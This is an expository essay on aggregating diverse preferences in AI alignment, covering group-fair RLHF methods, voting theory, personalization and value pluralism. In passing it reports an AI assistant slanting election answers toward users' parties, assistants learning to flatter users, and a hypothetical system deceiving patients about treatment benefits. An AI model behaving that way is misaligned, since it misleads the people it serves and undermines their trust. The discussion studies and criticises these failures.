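Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues applied the worst-off rule to RLHF in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They train the policy to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The rule comes from egalitarian social choice theory, in which society should maximize the utility of whoever has least.

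*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule for controversial topics that uses approval instead of utility. Let a_g(y) be the percentage of people on side g who say that answer y fairly includes their perspective. The system should give the answer with the highest approval among those for which a_1(y) = a_2(y). A developer can measure approval by showing people the answer and asking them.

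In the following example, each rule selects a different default, shown in bold.

| Default | Utility for the 80% | Utility for the 20% | Average utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Approval (80% / 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 5 | 90% / 10% |
| One main warning | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 3 | **3** | 80% / 40% |
| Full list | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | **4** | 6 | 30% / 90% |
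| Both views explained | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 4 | **70% / 70%** |

The average favours the majority because the majority is four times as large as the minority. The worst-off rule selects the full list, even though each member of the majority loses six units and each member of the minority gains five. The regret rule selects a compromise. Stray's equal approval rule selects an explanation of both views, which is only the third choice of each group. People can find an answer fair to their view without finding it useful, so this rule suits political questions better than medical ones.

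The hospital can also choose something between the average and the worst-off rule. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that score an answer by

((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people affected. At α = 0 this is the average. As α grows, low utilities count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. (At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean.) In the hospital's case, α = 0 selects no warnings, α = 1 selects one main warning and α = 10 selects the full list. The statistics can't tell the hospital which α is right.

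### What comparisons can support

If the hospital knows its patients only through comparisons, it can learn differences in utility but not absolute levels. Suppose the 20% get five more units from every default than the table shows. They would make the same choices, so no number of comparisons could show which utilities are right, but the worst-off rule would select one main warning instead of the full list.

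Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem limits how a rule can combine the utilities of different types of user into a score for each answer. Adding a separate constant to each type's utilities doesn't change the comparison data, so it shouldn't change the ranking of answers either. If utilities can take any value in a range, the difference between two answers' scores can then depend only on what each type gains or loses between them. These differences must also add up, so the change in score from A to B plus the change from B to C must equal the change from A to C. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, only a weighted average of the types' utilities meets these requirements. This excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities.

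The proof does not apply to the regret rule, because adding a constant to a group's utilities raises what it gets and the best it could get by the same amount, so its regret stays the same. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside their theorem because it also uses the utilities of other answers, as regret does. This gives regret a similar weakness, since considering another option can change the rule's choice even if nobody gets that option. Suppose the hospital considers a booklet that the 20% value at 10 and the 80% at 0. The minority's regret for every other default rises by 5, and the rule switches from one main warning to the full list, although nobody gets the booklet.

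The average also assumes that both groups choose equally randomly, because comparisons measure utility relative to the randomness in people's choices. If the 20% cared five times as much about every difference but also chose five times as randomly, their choices would look the same. Multiplying their utilities by five to account for this would make one main warning the best default on average, at 8.6.

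The proof is therefore a strong objection to calculating a minimum from comparisons alone, but not to protecting the worst-off. A developer can ask people whether each answer is acceptable, which would give their utilities a meaningful zero. She can also give a minority extra weight, which the theorem permits. In the hospital's case, a weight between 50% and 60% for the minority selects one main warning, and a higher weight selects the full list. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight everyone equally, but call the choice "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that policymakers may want to favour disadvantaged people.

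### Training for the average and the worst-served group

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) aims to help the worst-served group without ignoring the others. Each group keeps its own data and returns only a reward for each of the language model's outputs. The method keeps a running average h of each group's rewards and weights the group in proportion to e^((1−h)/0.1). A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, but every group keeps some influence. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average.

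The method combines the weighted rewards using a logarithm of exponentials, but with many groups the result is close to a weighted average whose weights change during training. Each reward measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's output matches a group's survey answers. The rewards therefore share a zero, unlike utilities learned from comparisons, but two groups may not be equally satisfied with a score of 0.8.

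In one set of tests, the researchers had a model rank the possible replies to survey questions and compared its ranking with each group's own. The table gives the results for countries, using a version of Gemma 2, and for US demographic groups, using a version of Llama 3.2.

| Training rule | Countries, average | Worst-served country | US groups, average | Worst-served US group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
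| Average reward | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.270 |
| Lowest reward | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.285 |

The largest improvement Srewa and colleagues report is 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461 for the worst-served country. When the same Gemma model predicted the percentage of people who gave each reply, the worst-served country gained only 4%, from 0.812 to 0.843.

APPA did better than the lowest-reward rule even for the worst-served country. This couldn't happen if training found the best policy under each rule, because the best policy under the lowest-reward rule gives the worst-served group the highest score possible. The result therefore shows which rule is easier to train with, not which is fairer. Srewa and colleagues suggest that training on the lowest reward discards useful information from the other groups and can stall. For the US groups, the lowest-reward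 rule was slightly better than APPA for the worst-served group and clearly worse on average, which is the usual trade-off. The tests used models with at most three billion parameters, and used another model's predictions in place of the groups' actual survey answers.

### Averaging people's moral judgments

A shared rule can leave a minority with very little influence even when the system has a separate model of every person. On the Moral Machine website, people chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should harm if it had to harm one. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, or 14 each on average. They fitted a preference vector to each person, averaged the vectors, and proposed using the average to decide new dilemmas. They tested the averaging step on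 this data. They had tested the fitting of individual vectors on artificial data, but couldn't do the same here because nobody knows which option the real voters' combined preferences would select.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses the averaging step for two groups. In its model, everyone in a group has the same preference vector, both groups' vectors have the same length, and the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of cases in which the groups disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. The averaged vector lies between the two, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 20%, this geometry gives the following results.

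| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority wins less than its 20% share of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups disagree more. This follows from maximizing average utility, because averaging the vectors also averages the utilities they produce. A 20% minority wins a dispute only if each of its members has more than four times as much at stake as each member of the majority. That rarely happens when the groups have nearly opposite preferences, because a case that matters greatly to one group also matters greatly to the other. Improving the estimates is therefore not enough for someone who thinks a fifth of the population should win a fifth of its disputes. They have to reject average utility as the goal.

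People may also misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate its differences from the minority so that the average equals the majority's true vector. At any equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 20%, such an equilibrium exists whenever the angle between the groups is below about 165°.

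Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in this two-group case, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A system could instead pick one person at random and follow her preferences. The minority then wins 20% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that this method leaves too much to chance, which is a serious drawback when the decision is whom a car should hit. Feffer and colleagues think better voting rules won't be enough and that groups may also need a way to debate their differences.

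### Different answers for overlapping groups

An assistant with user accounts can often give different people different answers. The developer could train one policy for each group if every user belonged to only one, but one user can be a nurse, a parent and over 65. Ten such characteristics have up to 1,024 combinations, and most of these would contain too few people to learn from.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method for overlapping groups. It works on one question with a fixed list of possible answers. For each group, it keeps a lottery that assigns a probability to each answer. When a user makes a comparison, the method updates the lotteries of all the groups she belongs to. It draws her answer from a mixture of those lotteries, with more weight on the ones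 that have been beating the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds of training. Each user needs to give only one comparison.

The method's guarantee holds for every group at once. It limits the margin by which any single lottery could beat the learned policy among a group's members, where the margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users in the group. With 100,000 users, six groups, four possible answers, a 5% chance of failure, and the same constraint on the policy as in the paper's experiments, the limit is 0.14 for a group that includes everyone and 0.45 for a group with a tenth of the users. For a group with a hundredth of the users, the formula gives 1.6, which is no guarantee because the margin can never exceed 1. The limit grows very slowly with the number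 of groups named, but small groups still need a lot of data for the guarantee to be useful.

With enough data, the guarantee also limits each group's distortion. If people choose as reliably as in the earlier examples (β = 4.6), every group gets at least 43% of the average utility that its own best lottery would give it. Nash learning guarantees the same percentage only for the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues contrast this with methods that minimize the largest loss of any group, which can leave a group that isn't the worst-served far below its own best result.

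Because groups overlap, a guarantee for each group doesn't always extend to the whole population. Suppose a third of patients are parents under 65, a third are over 65 without children, and a third are parents over 65. All of them want warnings, but only the parents over 65 get them. Half of all parents and half of all patients over 65 are well served, but only a third of all patients are. The developer can prevent this by adding a group that contains everyone.

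Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from these ratings and measured the results on people held out of training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
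|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| GLHF with one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-served group got about 93% of the utility it could have had, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Both methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised the population's average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than random coffees would have. Under GLHF, the worst-served group did slightly better than it would have with random coffees.

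The researchers call the study exploratory. They chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and three of the groups had preferences opposed to those of the whole sample, which is where a shared policy does worst. The main test also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, a case the theory's guarantee doesn't cover. With some randomness in the choices (β = 4), the figures were similar (1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning). The guarantee covers only groups that the developer names in advance, and demographic groups like these can predict poorly what their members want.

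### When a group is alike enough to share an answer

Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members have the same favourite. Let W be the group's average utility under its best lottery, and let D be how much more its members would get on average if each received her own favourite answer. D is therefore the cost of treating them as one. With enough data, the group's average utility under GLHF is at least

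W − (c − 1)D

where c is the worst-case distortion, about 2.34 at β = 4.6.

Suppose a group's members would get an average of 0.90 from their own favourites and 0.88 from the best shared answer. The gap between them, D, is 0.02, so GLHF guarantees the members at least 0.88 − 1.34 × 0.02 = 0.853, which is 97% of the best shared result. The general guarantee is only 43% of that result. If the best shared answer gave them 0.60 instead, D would be 0.30 and the formula would guarantee 0.20, which is less than the general guarantee of 0.26. The formula improves on the general guarantee only if D is below about 43% of W, the average from the best shared answer.

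D is zero if all members have the same favourite answer and the constraint on the policy lets the system always give it, even if they disagree about all the other answers. Whether people can share an answer therefore depends on the available answers as well as on the distance between their preference vectors. Two users with very different vectors may both want a short answer with one warning. Two others may have weights of +0.1 and −0.1 on warnings and need different answers, although a clustering algorithm would probably pool them.

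Sharing may do little harm for pairs like the second, because people with weak preferences lose little when they don't get their favourite. D reflects this because it measures lost utility, not the number of people who disagree. But a developer can't calculate D from one comparison per person. She would need ratings or many comparisons from at least a sample of each group.

### The case against tailored answers

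Tailoring can cause problems even when the system knows what each user prefers, because some answers inform people about matters they have to decide together. In the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy looked for such an effect among 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension put each question to ChatGPT four times through the user's own account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers were personalized.

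With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If slant follows a bell curve, that would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to the 54th. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers also compared pairs of answers given with memory off. The difference in slant between a personalized answer and an unpersonalized one was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference within those pairs. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

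These results are preliminary, and the audit measured answers, not their effect on votes. The average shift is small, and some tailoring is reasonable, such as giving a voter who cares about farming more detail on farm policy. But the participants sent the same prescribed questions with memory on and off, and none of the questions asked for a partisan emphasis. A user who sees only her own answers also cannot easily tell that her neighbour's answers emphasize different things.

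Stray's equal-approval rule suggests a way to test the system. Researchers could show Republicans the answers that Democrats received, and vice versa, and ask both groups whether each answer fairly includes their perspective. An answer adapted only in length or vocabulary should pass, but one that leaves out the other side's best argument should fail. This test would be better than requiring the system to have no influence on opinions. Stray warns that a system trained to leave people's views unchanged could hide important information, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

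Shirali and colleagues likewise think that one policy for everyone may be better where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. The assistant in the medicine example can give a shorter explanation to a user who dislikes long ones, but whether a drug is dangerous with alcohol doesn't depend on her preferences or those of similar users.

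## Whether similar choices show shared values

Every pooling method described so far assumes that people who have made similar choices will keep doing so. But people can make the same choice for different reasons, and they may then choose differently when given a new option.

### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose two users of a recipe assistant refuse meat, Ana for her heart and Ben because he objects to killing animals. Over several years they make the same choices, so a clustering algorithm would group them together. Then shops begin to sell cultured meat, grown from animal cells without killing an animal. Ben may be glad to try it, while Ana may refuse it like any other meat.

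Suppose the assistant's two features are meat and slaughter. Ana's weights on them are −4 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and −4. An ordinary meat dish has one unit of each feature, so both users value it 4 units less than an equally tasty vegetable dish, and both pick the vegetable dish 98% of the time. Cultured meat has the meat feature but not the slaughter feature. When the meat dish is made with cultured meat, Ana still picks the vegetable dish 98% of the time, but Ben picks it half the time.

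This is an extreme case of the untested dimensions discussed earlier. Other users' data can't supply the missing information, because hardly anybody's food choices separated meat from slaughter before cultured meat existed. A developer might not even have thought to record meat and slaughter as two features.

Vegetarians disagree about whether to eat cultured meat. *Investigating the market for cultivated meat as pet food* reports a survey in which 238 vegans and vegetarians said whether they would eat it themselves. About 16% said yes, 19% were unsure and 65% said no.

 

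The figures don't show each person's motive, but motives vary. *How Do Consumers Perceive Cultured Meat in Croatia, Greece, and Spain?* reports that people who ate no meat were more likely than others to have given it up for animals or the environment, and less likely to have done so for their health. In one group that still ate meat often, health was the more likely reason for cutting down.

Even a known motive may predict the next choice poorly. *Do Conventional Meat-Purchase Motivations Predict Acceptance of Cultured Meat?* found that Polish meat eaters' reasons for buying ordinary meat explained little of their attitude to cultured meat. The study did not test people who refuse meat, as Ana and Ben do, but its result is a reason to be cautious about inferring too much from one stated motive. Ben, for example, may object to slaughter and also find cultured meat disgusting.

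### What a preference leaves out

In a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, the economist Amartya Sen criticizes his own field for using one preference ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He questions whether a single ranking can represent all four.

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) illustrates them with his example of torture. If knowing that others suffer torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that the two differ in the reason for the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it.

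Suppose Ben refuses meat out of moral commitment, and a cook secretly puts meat stock in his soup. He enjoys the soup and never finds out, but he has eaten something he thinks is wrong to eat. He didn't refuse meat to feel better, so a utility function fitted to his choices may predict them well without measuring his welfare. A developer who averages such functions to find what makes people best off would count his moral conviction as a personal benefit.

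In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend this criticism to AI. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that has only their preferences is unlikely to generalize them to new options in ways people would endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that attempts to repair preference data, such as discounting choices made under addiction, rely on standards from outside the data.

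Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that treating values as additional weighted features is a useful start, but they doubt that it captures a value such as helpfulness. To judge whether an answer is helpful, a system has to work out what the person is trying to do and whether the answer serves that aim.

Adding up weighted features also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, a small pay rise in the second country should make her prefer it, but she may remain just as undecided. If she picks each country half the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns them equal utilities and wrongly predicts that any pay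 rise will make her favor the second country.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then chooses. For Ana and Ben, the assistant would evaluate cultured meat separately on health and animal welfare. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone may not reveal people's values, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about the meanings of words. An assistant could also learn more about Ben's view of cultured meat by asking him about slaughter than by observing many more refusals of steak.

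Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for some purposes. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, so a single score may be adequate. The researchers also point out that RLHF annotators often judge whether an answer meets a stated standard, such as harmlessness, instead of reporting what they would want as users. Two annotators may therefore choose alike because they are following the same instructions. Pooling their judgments could help a system learn the standard, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they share values.

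People who made similar choices in the past can also come to hold different values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat preferences as homogeneous and static, even within pluralist frameworks. Methods that learn different preferences for different users do not treat them as homogeneous, but many methods do treat them as static, because they estimate one fixed vector from everything a person has chosen. Someone who gave up meat last month still has a long history of choices that matches a meat eater's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people may change because they learn something, reflect on their values or adapt to poor circumstances, and that a system cannot decide which changes to respect from preferences alone.

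### When disagreement is a mistake

Whether a system should preserve a disagreement depends on what people disagree about. On some questions, one side is wrong, and combining many judgments can reveal which. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance of being right. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

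| Each person's chance of being right | 1 person | 11 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong.

The independence of people's errors matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but a common misconception lowers this to 30% on the rest. Each person is right 60% of the time overall. But the majority vote of a large group will be right on only about 75% of the questions, and adding more voters won't raise it above that, because the misconception misleads most of them on the same questions.

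*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated and overestimated extreme poverty.

Pooling similar users can make this problem worse. Suppose 70% of users know that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol and 30% believe it is safe. A majority of all users would give the right answer, but an algorithm that grouped people by their choices might put the 30% together and learn that their group prefers the false answer. On a factual question like this, the developer needs independent, well-informed judges, whether or not they resemble the user, or better still a check against medical evidence.

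Value pluralists think some moral disputes are unlike factual ones. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known of them, held that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no common measure to settle which should prevail, so two people can rank them differently without either being mistaken. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls made the related argument that careful, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and religion because the evidence is complex, they weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences.

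Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, reply that disagreement alone does not show that both sides are right. People once disagreed about slavery, and its defenders were wrong. Berlin and Rawls can accept this, because Berlin regarded the conflicting values as objective and Rawls's argument leaves open whether one side of a reasonable dispute is right. Realists can also accept that some choices between values have no single best answer.

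Even if moral questions have correct answers, as moral realists hold, that does not justify settling them by vote. Condorcet's theorem supports voting only if people are more likely to find the correct answer than to miss it. A developer can test annotators' factual accuracy on questions with known answers, but she has no comparable answer key for disputed moral questions.

Some judgments mix fact and value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators fail to recognize certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving priority to the people most affected by the harm, partly because those people often know more about it. If 101 annotators each recognize an insult 40% of the time, their majority will recognize it only 2% of the time. A majority of eleven better-informed people who are each right 80% of the time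 would be right about 99% of the time. This assumes that there is a right answer and that the eleven judge independently.

A developer can partly separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by giving people the same evidence and asking again. If two annotators then agree about whether an answer is safe, they probably differed about the facts. If they still disagree, they may weigh risk and convenience differently, or one of them may distrust the evidence. Asking for their reasons would help distinguish these cases.

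### Being judged by what similar people want

The new user of the chat assistant may object to pooling even when its predictions are accurate, because she wants the system to treat her as an individual. Philosophers have examined a similar complaint about discrimination.

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition, by which one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. By this definition, a system can use other people's data and still treat a user as an individual, and it could fail to do so by ignoring such data when it is useful. It would also fail if it ignored the user's own five comparisons. Full pooling comes close to ignoring them when thousands of other people's choices outweigh hers, while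 partial pooling gives her choices more weight.

Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a particular kind of disrespect into a general duty to use evidence carefully. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, or their capacity to shape their own lives. His account allows statistical inference, but it requires us to give reasonable weight to the choices by which a person has defined herself and to leave room in our predictions for her to choose differently. One of his examples of failing to do this is an employer who rejects an applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

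Eidelson's account suggests a limit on pooling that the statistical formulas don't capture. Those formulas weight a person's choices by how many there are and how much they vary, not by how much they reflect who she is. A decision to give up meat may reflect that far more than a preference for short recipes does. Letting similar users' tastes override that decision is more disrespectful to her than misjudging how long she likes her recipes.

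Munch and Knudsen add that judging people by a social category, without evidence of their own beliefs, desires or intentions, disregards their individuality. In their example, an admissions officer rejects Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Pooling by past choices is less open to this objection than pooling by gender or race, because the choices are evidence of what the user herself wants. But if she has never made a choice about medicines, the system still relies on other people's desires to predict hers.

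The officer was also protecting his college at Muhammad's expense, whereas the assistant makes its prediction to help the user. This weakens her complaint but does not remove it. If you tell a friend that you don't eat meat and he orders you a steak because most people your age like steak, he has disregarded you even if he meant well.

### Predicting for someone who cannot answer

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who cannot communicate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* proposes predicting what the patient would want from the preferences of similar patients in similar situations. Doctors and relatives might learn, for example, that 90% of such patients would want a breathing tube. The prediction could inform the relatives' decision or, more radically, replace it.

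*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* distinguishes two standards. The first requires only that the prediction match what the patient would choose. The second also requires that it rest on information the patient would accept, or at least not reject, as relevant to her preferences. A patient might accept a prediction based on people who share her religious convictions but reject an equally accurate one based on people who share her postcode.

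In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to predict a patient's preferences with a language model fine-tuned on data from or about that patient. They cite a prototype of a similar system with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers report that this is at least as good as typical estimates of accuracy for relatives and other human surrogates. That is encouraging for patients who left no instructions, but even at that accuracy the system would be wrong about three times in ten. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* warns that predictions may fail patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender, or whom the training data represent poorly.

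Refusing to pool makes mistakes far more common for people with typical tastes, as in the earlier example of a user with five comparisons. For an unconscious patient who left no instructions, refusing to use a predictor leaves the choice to a surrogate, who may be inaccurate and under great stress, or to a doctor. A new user with no data will get a default that reflects either other users' preferences or the developer's.

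The complaint is therefore strongest when the system could easily have asked. An assistant that guesses whether a user wants warnings when it could ask her has a weaker excuse than a doctor who has to guess what an unconscious patient wants. But questions take time, and a user may reasonably prefer a good guess about recipe length to a long questionnaire.

### Correction, consent and privacy

If a system guesses what a user wants, she needs a way to correct it, and her correction has to count as more than another data point. In the earlier example, a user wanted warnings, but after five comparisons partial pooling estimated her preference at +0.60, where a positive number means leaving warnings out. If the system treated "always include warnings" as a sixth comparison, the estimate would fall only to +0.54 and the warnings would still be missing. The system should follow such a statement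 as an instruction and use pooled data only for preferences she hasn't stated.

People can also correct predictions about themselves in advance. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's treatment instructions while she is still well, for her to edit and approve. She might approve the draft without much thought, so the form should make it as easy to reject a prediction as to accept it.

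Consent is more complicated, because pooling involves both the people who supply the data and the people who receive predictions based on it, often without knowing whose choices shaped them. A user who withdraws her data stops contributing to other people's predictions, but the system can still use the remaining data to make predictions about her. To give her real control, the developer has to let her refuse those predictions too. But if people with unusual tastes withdraw their data, the system will have fewer similar users to learn from when it makes predictions for the next person like them.

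Pooling can also expose information that people never chose to reveal. If users with a certain illness ask distinctive questions, a system may infer the illness from a new user's choices and adapt its answers accordingly. Someone who sees her screen could then guess the illness too. Earp and colleagues list privacy among the main concerns about their own proposal, along with the risk that social media posts do not reflect a patient's authentic views.

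Small pools can reveal one user's preferences to another. If two users have given the same number of ratings, and the system shows one of them that their pooled average is 5, she can combine this with her own average of 2 to work out that the other user's is 8. Larger pools make such calculations harder, but they are more likely to misrepresent people with unusual tastes. The people who benefit most from a small, closely matched pool may therefore also face the greatest privacy risk.

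### Being predicted and being represented

Predicting a person's choice correctly does not involve her in making it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* distinguishes a predicted preference from one that a patient has deliberately formed, reflected on and authorized for later use. When a patient edits and approves a draft of her instructions, the prediction becomes closer to her own decision.

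The same distinction applies to groups. Suppose the hospital correctly predicts that 20 of its 100 patients want warnings and takes their preferences into account when it sets its default. Those patients still haven't had a chance to argue for the warnings. One might have described a bad reaction to a medicine and changed other patients' minds. Members of a cluster of similar users also usually don't know that the cluster exists, so they can't appoint a spokesperson or object to a decision as a group.

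Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate the standards for its role, instead of having developers infer those standards by adding up preferences. In their example, users say they would enjoy an assistant that generates copyrighted stories. Even if most users want this, the copyright holders could have a reasonable claim to a veto because their rights are at stake, however few of them there are.

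Representation also has drawbacks. People who attend meetings may differ from those who stay away, and nobody can negotiate every answer an assistant gives. Predicting preferences is a sensible way to choose the length of a recipe, but it is a poor substitute for discussion when setting a rule that binds everyone, though it can inform that discussion.

### Standards that hold whatever people prefer

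Some critics argue that certain standards should not depend on preferences. Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should train AI to be competent, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they want AI to adapt to local conventions and legitimate differences in values. They count a difference as legitimate if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and a system can adopt either side without breaching the limits.

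Their strongest evidence is that people say they want honest and accurate AI but reward answers that flatter them by agreeing more consistently than answers that correct them. Pooling could spread this effect to new users. If thousands of similar users preferred reassuring answers, the assistant would learn to reassure a new user before she had shown that preference. With a fixed standard of accuracy, the assistant could adopt the group's gentle tone without repeating the group's mistakes.

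The limits also apply to well-meant deception. A system aiming only at good outcomes might exaggerate a treatment's benefits to keep patients taking it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this even if it worked, though they would let the system choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does. Likewise, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

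An obvious objection is that someone has to choose the standards. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice belongs to a tradition, but they answer that each standard can be tested by something other than popularity. For example, evidence can test accuracy, and outcomes can test competence. This answer is good for accuracy but less convincing for competence, because someone must first decide which outcomes matter. Kazeev and Phan themselves treat that decision as a question of values when people disagree about the goal.

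Physical punishment of children, one of their own examples, shows the difficulty. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe parents need to use it to raise a child properly, and note that it remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant could accurately describe the harms, break no law and still advise a parent who wanted obedience above all on using it. To refuse, it would need a further standard that puts the child's health above the parent's goal. That standard is easy to defend, but it is a moral judgment that does not follow from accuracy, honesty or lawfulness.

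Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave such judgments to negotiation among the people affected. Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiation may endorse harmful values if the participants hold them. Negotiators need limits, such as protection for children who cannot take part, and somebody has to set those limits too. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. People could then see which standards a developer had chosen and argue against them, which is much harder when the standards are implicit in a reward model's training data.
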